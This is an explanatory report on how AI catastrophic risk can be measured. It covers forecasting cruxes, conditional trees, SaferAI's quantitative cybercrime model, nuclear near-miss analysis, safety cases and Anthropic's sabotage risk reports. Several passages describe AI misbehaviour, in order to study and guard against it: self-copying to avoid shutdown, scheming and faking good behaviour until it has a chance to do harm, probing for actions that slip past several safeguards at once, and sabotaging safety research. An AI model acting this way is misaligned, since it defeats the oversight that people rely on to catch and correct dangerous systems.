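The person's initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, so the answer would resolve about 5% of it. At least half of the participants in each group had a question whose answer would be 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe.

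One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, while its absence would reassure the concerned group. However, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical member of the concerned group only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

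Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose both sides give a crux event a 20% chance. A concerned person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% would raise that to 40% if the event happened and lower it to 15% if it didn't, while a sceptic at 1% would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap between them would become 37 points or 14.5, but its average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, would be 19, the same as now. On average, learning the outcome of a crux brings two people closer only if they disagreed about how likely it was. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI made similar short-run forecasts, so there may be few such disagreements to settle by 2030.

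Alignment research was also the most important crux for the concerned group, while lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI were the most important for the sceptics. People often discuss near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities, but these were poor cruxes.

### Conditional trees

To look for better indicators, the institute ran a separate project in which it interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events at successive dates that would change this estimate, and said by how much.

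The answers form a tree, with events as nodes and numbers on the connections between them. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures for an infection. Vaccination halves a person's chance of infection, and learning that a vaccinated person has been exposed then multiplies it by 3.5. If the starting chance is 10%, it falls to 5% and then rises to 17.5%.

The researchers turned the interviewees' events into 75 precise forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the extinction risk. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. The most informative question was about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response. It would resolve about 6% of the superforecasters'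 uncertainty, compared with about 0.3% for the best platform question.

These scores are rough because they come from only eight people, some of whose forecasts were snap judgements. They also measure how much forecasters expect to learn from the events, and nobody can yet check whether those events are good warning signs. Still, if a tracker of AI risk can follow only a few indicators, asking specialists what would change their minds seems a better way to choose them than counting clicks.

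The institute does not know how the indicators are related. METR might find power-seeking in the same year that AI systems begin to write and deploy other AI systems, and both might reflect a single jump in capability. A forecaster who reacted fully to each would count the same evidence twice.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

A condition can raise a forecast without itself causing any danger. Experts questioned by McCaslin and colleagues thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems had taken over important administrative decisions by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Will Aldred, commenting on the project's forum summary, found this surprising because such an event might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk.

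The event could raise the estimate, because it would be evidence that the world contains dangerous AI, and still make the world safer if it prompted a response. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration would lower its estimate after a series of escalating warning events that killed many people or did great damage, mostly for Aldred's reason. McCaslin and colleagues had not asked their interviewees to include only causes in the trees.

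The same problem can make a good safeguard look harmful. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of being hard to control, and governments would impose strict rules in 90% of the worlds where it is hard to control and 20% of the worlds where it isn't. Suppose also that the rules halve the risk, from 20% to 10% where AI is hard to control and from 1% to 0.5% where it isn't. AI is then hard to control in most of the worlds with strict rules, so an honest forecaster will put the risk at about 5.5% if governments impose the rules and 1.6% if they don't.

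A better question would fix the danger in advance, either by asking about the same AI system with and without the rules or by telling forecasters to assume that governments adopted the rules for unrelated reasons. Williams and colleagues came close to this by holding AI's capability constant while adding safeguards, although a world that passes strict screening laws might also be safer in other ways. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's comparison is weaker, since a world of rapid AI progress may also have fiercer competition and less regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says the scenarios only "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

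Conditional forecasts are also difficult to score, because organisers can grade them only if the condition comes true. The panel's median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance has little reason to think hard about the forecast for rapid progress, because they doubt it will ever be scored.

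Small details can decide whether an event counts. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models on export-control grounds. The suspension did not count under the panel's question about restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models. If other forecasts had been conditional on a yes to that question, they would have stayed unscored despite a major government intervention.

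Even when a condition comes true, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the fivefold difference in the risk of a global catastrophe between slow and rapid progress will remain a judgement even after 2030. Active Site, by contrast, could compare both conditions because it randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI.

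## Risk models and near-miss records

An expert who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe has combined many smaller judgements, and nobody else can see how. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation avoid this by building a risk model. They list the ways a disaster could happen, split each into a sequence of steps, and estimate how often the sequence starts, how likely each step is and how much harm would follow. If new evidence changes one estimate, they can recalculate the total risk.

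For a single scenario, the basic formula is

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

An attack's probability of success is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attack has nine steps, each with a 74% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 7% of the time. If AI makes each step slightly easier, raising its chance to 80%, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time, or about twice as often.

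### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), from the research group SaferAI, adapts this approach to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) then applies it in nine models of cyberattacks, with harm measured in dollars.

The team combined types of attacker, target and method, which can yield hundreds of scenarios, and kept nine that seemed realistic and likely to benefit from AI. These ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's top hackers. The team split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated the risk without AI.

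One scenario is ransomware against small firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment. The team assumed 10 gangs that each make 200 attacks a year, a 6.4% chance that each attack succeeds, and a loss of about $0.8 million per success. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of about $102 million a year.

The team could partly check this baseline. It implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransom. Scaling that up to everyone they think works in ransomware gives about $600 million, reasonably close to one published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But the check can't confirm the individual numbers, since twice as many gangs each making half as many attacks would give the same total.

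To add AI to the risk model, the team measured what a system can do using two benchmarks, Cybench, which consists of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They then asked experts how likely a gang with full access to an AI system would be to complete a given step if a particular benchmark task were the hardest the system could solve.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. For the small-firm ransomware model alone, each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, then discuss them with the others and revise them. This takes up to a month of part-time work, so for the other eight scenarios the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. A human expert reviewed its answers for implausible estimates.

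Each estimate consists of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. The team fits a curve to each set of answers. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. For ransomware attacks on small firms, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts gave these yearly losses.

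| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The near-doubling of the most likely loss is small compared with the first range, whose top is about 200 times its bottom. The ratio between the rows may still be more reliable than either total, because the same simulated experts produced both rows. If they overestimated the number of gangs in one, they probably did so in the other.

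The true uncertainty is probably even larger. The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did and expected AI to help attackers less. In the one scenario both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

In two scenarios, the estimated risk with the AI of 2025 was lower than with no AI at all. The simulated experts thought the tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues trace part of the drop to the ranges the simulated experts gave. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the fitted curve has a mean of

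(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the baseline allows for 4 to 58 gangs, with 12 most likely, the mean is about 18. If a simulated expert also gives 12 as most likely but narrows the range to 8 to 16, the mean is 12. The estimated risk falls by a third even though the most likely number hasn't changed. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

### When a new AI system scores higher

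Analysts can reuse the experts' answers for later systems. They convert a new system's benchmark results into a capability level, look up the experts' estimates for that level and rerun the simulation. They need no new interviews, so the risk estimate can follow AI progress much faster than a yearly survey can.

The conversion is crude. The team ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of in October 2025 had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three harder tasks.

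Benchmarks also saturate. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got a perfect score on the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran. Claude Opus 4.6 had already done the same. Where the risk model relies on Cybench, it treats two such systems as equal, even if one is a far better hacker.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have beaten that trend. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the testing lab Irregular released a new benchmark of offensive cyber tasks in June. But switching to a new benchmark requires new estimates from the experts, and the switch itself could make the estimated risk jump.

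The models also leave out much of what would count as progress in safety. They treat attackers as having unrestricted access to the AI system and don't include new defences, so a developer could block most misuse of its system without changing the estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest including the probability that an attacker gets access. If AI adds $100 million to expected yearly losses and safeguards keep out 60% of attackers, the estimated increase would fall to $40 million.

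### Many small questions or one large one

*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the SaferAI team's summary on the forum LessWrong, drew a more basic objection from one commenter, who suggested showing experts everything known about a new AI system and asking them directly to estimate the yearly damage. Experts answering that question can allow for effects that the model omits, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals and heavy losses pushing firms to improve their defences.

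The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret them more consistently, and cited some older research that supports breaking questions up. But they conceded that their models treat the factors as independent, which can distort the total. Suppose there are either 5 or 15 gangs and the chance of success is either 3% or 9%, with both values of each equally likely. If the two factors are unrelated, the average of their product is 10 × 6%, or 0.6. If there are 15 gangs exactly when the chance of success is 9%, the average is half of (5 × 3% + 15 × 9%), or 0.75, which is 25% higher.

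The commenter may well be right that direct questions would give a better total, though nobody in the exchange had tested this. A breakdown is more useful for learning why two experts disagree or which defence would help most. The team hopes to use both methods and check one against the other.

Neither the dollar figures nor the nine scenarios estimate catastrophic risk. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risk where rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, and they would model those events separately. SaferAI is working on a more qualitative approach for loss of control over AI.

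### Fifty years of estimates in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers call their version probabilistic risk assessment. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the frequency of each event that could start an accident by the chance that the safety systems then fail, and adding up the results. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and its backups fail once in 10,000 such events, this sequence contributes 0.05 × 0.0001, or five in a million per year.

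The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first systematic study of this kind, WASH-1400, in 1975. Regulators had previously argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, so they needed estimates of their probability.

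*Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that critics attacked WASH-1400 and that the NRC partially rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island the same year began with such minor events. The NRC later adopted a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

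WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so we would expect about one accident at that rate, or two at the NRC's benchmark rate. Three major accidents have occurred, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least three is about 8% when one is expected and 32% when two are.

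The 1975 estimate was therefore probably too low for the world as a whole, although it covered American designs, and Chernobyl's design was very different. Three accidents in half a century are too few to show whether the true rate is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 10,000.

### Giving each near miss a number

Near misses are much more common than accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to learn from them. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim was to assess the combined risk from all operating plants.

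Analysts enter the actual failures into a risk model of the plant and calculate the probability that they would have led to core damage. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if this conditional core damage probability is at least one in a million. It calls a precursor ["significant"](#) if the probability is at least one in a thousand, and NRC (1999) set a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year.

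On 24 July 2024, unit 1 of the South Texas Project nuclear plant lost its outside power supply. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and backup water pumps started. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, estimates that about one in 250,000 such events would end in core damage (a conditional probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶).

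Most of the risk of reactor core damage comes from a few events. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had a core damage probability above one in a million, and three, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, were above one in ten. Even with each event at the lowest probability in its band, the total is about 0.36 expected core damage accidents, and the top three events account for more than 80% of that.

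Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history, but two of them account for about 65% of the combined risk. An index that weights precursors by risk shows no significant trend over the decade.

Hunter takes the lack of rising trends as a sign that safety management is working. But with so few events, a moderate rise could easily go unnoticed. If the 74 precursors were split into two five-year periods, the second would need about 60% more than the first for the difference to be statistically significant.

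The number of precursors also depends on the counting rules. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 had a conditional probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than that of the South Texas event, but it didn't count as a precursor because the threshold for that type of event varies by plant and Waterford's was higher. Feedback is also fairly slow, since the NRC didn't release its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) until June 2026.

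### What carries over to AI

To score an AI near miss in this way, analysts need a model of what would have happened next. The ransomware model could provide one for a single type of crime. In its baseline, a gang that has reached the encryption step has an 80% chance of completing it, while a gang at the outset has a 6.4% chance of completing the whole attack. An attack stopped just before encryption would therefore count as a much nearer miss than one stopped at the start. Loss of control has no settled list of steps, so the conditional probability would mostly be a matter of opinion.

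Reactors also run for decades, so a near miss at a plant helps engineers estimate that plant's risk the next year. Leading AI systems change within months, so the developer may have replaced the system involved in a near miss by the time investigators understand what happened.

Correlated failures are a problem in both fields. Suppose a plant has three backup generators and each fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail eight times in a million. If a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, also disables all three once in 10,000 attempts, the figure rises to about 108 in a million. At Fukushima, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a failure in one could occur in all of them at once.

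An AI system pursuing its own aims might look for weaknesses in the defences against it, as criminals do and a plant's generators don't. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, all three miss one in a thousand. Against an opponent who looks for actions that all three miss, the share that gets through could be close to 10%. A system that behaved well whenever it expected to be checked might also leave few near misses to record.

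### Counting AI incidents

Several public projects collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database draws largely on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly occur.

The monitor logged the publication of one company's risk report as a hazard. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* explains, in AI-written text, that the report describes an unreleased model that could plausibly lead to harm. The report also cites recent cyber incidents inside the company. If Anthropic had built the same model and published nothing, the monitor would have had no report to log. Requiring companies to disclose more could therefore raise the number of logged hazards without making AI more dangerous.

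The number of recorded incidents depends on how many happen and what share people report. If the true number falls from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share reported rises from 5% to 10%, the number of new database entries rises from 50 to 80 a year. Incidents then appear to have risen by 60% when they have fallen by 20%. Growing use of AI can also raise the count even if each use becomes safer. The NRC can divide its count of accident precursors by years of reactor operation, but AI incident databases have no comparable measure of use.

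The law requires nuclear operators to report certain events, and the NRC received 165 such reports from power plants in 2024. Some events are still missed at first. Because of an oversight, NRC staff did not flag a hospital event from fiscal year 2023 in their reporting on nuclear materials until July 2025.

SaferAI's researchers are working on adding incident trackers to their risk models. Their 2025 methodology used benchmarks instead, partly because they judged reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

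## How the strength of a safety argument can be graded

A regulator could assess how well developers can justify claims that their systems are safe, instead of trying to measure danger with risk models and incident counts. If safety is keeping pace with capabilities, a developer should be able to argue for the safety of each more capable system at least as convincingly as it did for the last.

In 2024, AISI began studying safety cases with this problem in mind. Tests showing that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities were enough to argue that the models of the time were safe. More capable models might need other kinds of evidence, and AISI judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than the 2024 models.

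### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the case holds). Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The objective has to be an outcome, such as a low enough risk, so showing that the developer followed a procedure isn't enough.

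Suppose a company wants to sell an AI chemistry assistant. Its main claim is that, over the first year, the assistant will add no more than 0.01% to the chance of a chemical attack that kills over 1,000 people. It supports this with five sub-claims:

- The company has identified every step at which an amateur would need expert help.
- An assistant that fails the company's test tasks can't give useful help with those steps.
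- The assistant fails the tests even after testers train it to pass them.
- Software that customers add to the assistant won't make it capable enough within the year.
- Nobody will steal the model and retrain it.

The argument connects these sub-claims to the main claim: if amateurs get no help with the hard steps, the assistant will hardly ever be the reason an attempt succeeds. The evidence includes test results, a report by weapons specialists and a security audit. The company also assumes that customers can use the assistant only through the company's servers, which would let it withdraw the product if necessary.

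### Why the simplest argument stops working

This is an inability argument because it rests on what the assistant can't do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternatives and illustrates all four arguments with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | Why the chemistry assistant is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It can't help with the hard steps |
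| Control | The robber is in jail | Filters and monitors stop dangerous use |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It reliably refuses to help |
| Deference | The head of the security service says so | A trusted AI adviser has judged it safe |

Clymer and colleagues think tests of dangerous capabilities are practical and could provide very strong evidence. But they expect inability arguments to fail for systems that can automate half of the mental work in a large economy, because these systems would probably have some dangerous abilities too. For example, an assistant that can plan a difficult chemical synthesis for a drug company may also be able to help with a weapon. Developers can get early warning by testing easier versions of each task. If this year's assistant solves none of them and next year's solves most, the margin of safety has shrunk, even if both fail the full tests.

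Once the assistant passes the full tests, the company needs a different argument, and the alternatives are harder to establish. For a control argument, its testers must search for ways round the safeguards about as well as real attackers would. For a trustworthiness argument, it must show that the assistant will behave as well with millions of customers as it did in testing. Rare inputs could trigger behaviour that the tests never revealed, or a system could fake good behaviour until it had an opportunity to do harm. For a deference argument, someone must first show that the AI adviser is honest and competent. Clymer and colleagues rated arguments for practicality, strength and scalability to powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three.

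For some risks, developers already have to rely on more than the argument that their models are incapable of causing harm. In replies quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, Joshua Clymer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described their leading models as close to giving meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. Clymer thinks they could still make a strong safety case, because Anthropic's safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attacks by fairly skilled testers.

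### Putting probabilities on the parts

Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims about the chemistry assistant. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To be 95% sure of all five, the reviewers would have to be about 99% sure of each.

If the sub-claims may be related, reviewers can add up the doubts instead. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, so the probability that all five sub-claims are true is at least 75%. It could be as high as 95% if the same mistake would make all of them false.

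Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both calculations to part of a safety case about cyberattacks, using a method from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The part had only seven components, but reviewers would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence overall. Barrett and colleagues expect that to be extremely difficult, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

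A more thorough case can get a lower score. Suppose reviewers notice that the chemistry company has assumed, without saying so, that customers can't get the missing help by combining its assistant with a rival's. If they add this as a sixth sub-claim, also at 95%, the total drops from 77% to 74%, although the assistant is no more dangerous than before. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments for such effects, but these make assessments harder to compare.

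A high score may also come mostly from reviewers' prior optimism rather than from the evidence. If reviewers were 93% sure of a sub-claim before the tests and 95% sure afterwards, the tests raised their confidence by only two percentage points. Reporting both figures would show how much of the confidence came from testing.

The probabilities are usually expert opinions. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them more reproducible with a simulated Delphi panel. Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played roles such as economist or policy analyst and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were known, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters.

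They then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in the cyberattack case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and ten repeat runs produced similar answers. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since copies of one model are prone to the same errors. The narrow range also suggests that the panel could barely distinguish one flaw from another.

### Finding and counting doubts

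Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. A rebutting defeater directly contradicts a claim, for example if an amateur in a supervised trial gets useful help from the chemistry assistant. An undermining defeater discredits the evidence, for example if the testers used an old version of the assistant. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the assistant may fail the tests when it works alone but succeed when an amateur works with it.

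Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it. The company must refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or explicitly accept a small remaining risk.

The simplest score counts how many doubts the developer has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) calls this a "Baconian probability" and writes it as 9|12 if nine of twelve doubts are resolved. It isn't a probability, and nobody has defined how much confidence should rise with each resolved doubt. A careless team that raises three minor doubts and resolves them all gets 3|3, which looks better than a careful team's 18|20. The list of doubts is probably more useful for tracking than the score, because it shows which problems stay open from one system to the next.

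Developers have an incentive not to look hard for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team first challenge its own case, then bring in colleagues who didn't work on it, and finally outside reviewers. They compare this to a trial, where the prosecution and the defence each correct the other's bias. Outside reviewers of one missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch.

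Clymer and colleagues also propose that independent experts write an opposing "risk case" for regulators to read alongside the safety case. An inquiry into the crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft had earlier proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected that method.

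Reviewers could also grade an argument in words. On Clymer and colleagues' scale, a weak argument provides only supplementary evidence, a moderate one can make the risk acceptable when combined with others, and a strong one could do so alone. These grades are coarse, but reviewers can apply them to successive systems even when a developer switches from an inability argument to a control argument. If the best available argument fell from strong to moderate, that would be a warning sign that safety was not keeping pace with capabilities.

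### A weaker argument does not always mean more risk

The confidence score is separate from the risk. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such predictions have come true 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in the forecast. A forecast can also be a probability itself, such as a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, reviewers can be 77% confident that the chemistry assistant adds no more than 0.01% to the chance of an attack.

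The other 23% is not the probability of an attack. One of the sub-claims could be false and the assistant still harmless, for example if thieves stole the model but couldn't make use of it. To turn confidence into risk, reviewers also need to estimate how dangerous the assistant would be if the argument failed. Suppose the added risk is 0.01% if the argument holds and 1% if it fails. The overall figure is

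0.77 × 0.01% + 0.23 × 1% ≈ 0.24%.

The next version might be harder to assess, so confidence in the argument falls to 60%. But if the company has also introduced safeguards that limit the added risk to 0.1% when the argument fails, the overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 0.1%, or about 0.05%. The estimated risk has fallen by almost four-fifths even though the argument is weaker.

A developer can also raise its confidence score by making a weaker claim. For the same system, reviewers will be more confident that the added risk is below 1% than that it is below 0.01%. Scores for successive systems are therefore comparable only if the claim stays the same.

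### Keeping the argument up to date

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice. An argument that was sound at release can therefore fail a few months later.

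One remedy is to set a condition under which the safety case expires. An illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompts and added software, plus some further training. Once a system exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new case.

A dynamic safety case is one that developers update continuously as evidence comes in. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the idea, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires indicators that reveal possible violations of the safety claims. The chemistry company could rerun its tests every week with the best add-on software available. If the assistant passed more than 5% of them, the sub-claim about added software would lose its support, and so would the main claim.

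Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in AI safety cases to live measurements. A registry would store each approved version of a case, so that overseers could trace what had changed. The measurements would give fast feedback, but only about failures that someone had thought to measure. Barrett and colleagues found this problem in the cyberattack case, which relied on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack. Nobody could reliably estimate the risk from attacks the monitoring missed, because nobody knew what those attacks would be.

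Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to start well before release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that it would not be enough to observe that test planes don't crash. On this view, the chemistry company should also explain what it did during training to limit the assistant's knowledge of weapons.

### Bias, persuasion and invented precision

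Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects" because researchers would set out to argue that a model is safe. Clymer, however, has found that writing them clarifies thinking. It drew Clymer's attention to failures too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use, such as one copy of a model turning hostile and persuading the others to join it.

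Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They accept that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a document that merely serves to approve a decision already made. Greenblatt's worry seems most justified when a company intends to release the system regardless of what the safety case shows.

Good writing can also make a weak case look strong. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition even requires a safety case to be "compelling". Breaking the case into claims, arguments and evidence makes gaps easier to spot. Feakins and colleagues found such a gap in a published template, which cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks but gave no argument connecting the two. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work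 in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Practitioners are much more sceptical of confidence scores. Of the 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one had a positive opinion. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that some of these methods can give implausible results.

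Bloomfield and Rushby answer that they assign probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, and that the scores are meant for comparing arguments, since the absolute values mean little. Tracking requires comparison, so this defence is reasonable as long as the claim and the structure of the argument stay the same. It helps much less when a more capable system forces the developer to switch to a different kind of argument.

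### Many imperfect checks

Some researchers doubt that companies will be able to make high-confidence safety arguments for the most dangerous systems. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) considers AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. If it arrives within four years, he gives companies less than a 20% chance of showing that their total existential risk is below 0.25%. They would need to protect their models from the best state hackers and rule out scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims and waits for an opportunity to act on them. Even with unusually favorable evidence, he might put the chance of scheming at 3%, twelve times the limit.

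Greenblatt adds that a system may well be safe even if no one can prove it. He thinks analysing the risk is often more useful than arguing that the system is safe if development will go ahead anyway. Clymer also prefers risk reports for now, because they take less work and are more politically feasible.

Clymer is more optimistic about superintelligence and thinks developers could become over 90% confident that it is safe. They would start with an AI system they trust and have it develop and vouch for a slightly more capable one, which would do the same for the next. Each handover would have to be very reliable, because a chain of ten independent handovers that are each 99% reliable is only about 90% reliable overall.

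Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety" for AI roughly as capable as human experts. It recommends about half a dozen largely independent checks, including testing the model's behaviour, inspecting its internal workings and monitoring it after release. When a check finds a sign of misalignment, developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again, repeating this until the warning signs disappear.

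But the checks may share weaknesses, and each new attempt is another chance for a misaligned model to pass. Suppose the checks together catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only 5% of attempts do, about two-thirds of the models that pass are misaligned. A pass is therefore less reassuring after a long run of failed attempts.

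Anthropic expects the approach to become less reliable once AI systems are substantially better than people at reasoning, because those systems might find ways past the checks that no human tester would think of. To test the checks, Anthropic suggests that researchers build misaligned models designed to pass all of them. The share that pass could be tracked from one generation of systems to the next. Even if none passed, that would be only indirect evidence of safety, since researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

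## Company risk ratings and their outside reviews

Since October 2025 Anthropic has published ratings of the catastrophic risk from its own models, and the model-testing group METR has reviewed many of them. New ratings come out several times a year. The people who write them have seen unpublished test results and training methods that survey respondents and forecasters have not. But they are employees rating their employer's models, and they describe the risk in words instead of numbers.

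Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic AI risks, has required a risk report every three to six months since February 2026. Each report must cover all publicly released models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The policy uses the word catastrophe for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but sets no death toll or dollar figure for one.

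### From "very low" to "low"

The longest series of ratings concerns misalignment, the risk that a model does something harmful of its own accord. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

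In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. Anthropic's staff already used the model heavily, so the main worry was that it might tamper with their work, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic argued that its usual training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that tests had found none in Opus 4.6, and that the model very probably couldn't have hidden any. It added that Opus 4.6 was too weak at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do anything very ambitious under the existing safeguards.

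Part of this argument relied on Opus 4.6 closely resembling Opus 4.5, which many people had used without any sign that it was pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning would not cover every future model, because it works only if the previous model was similar and not much less capable.

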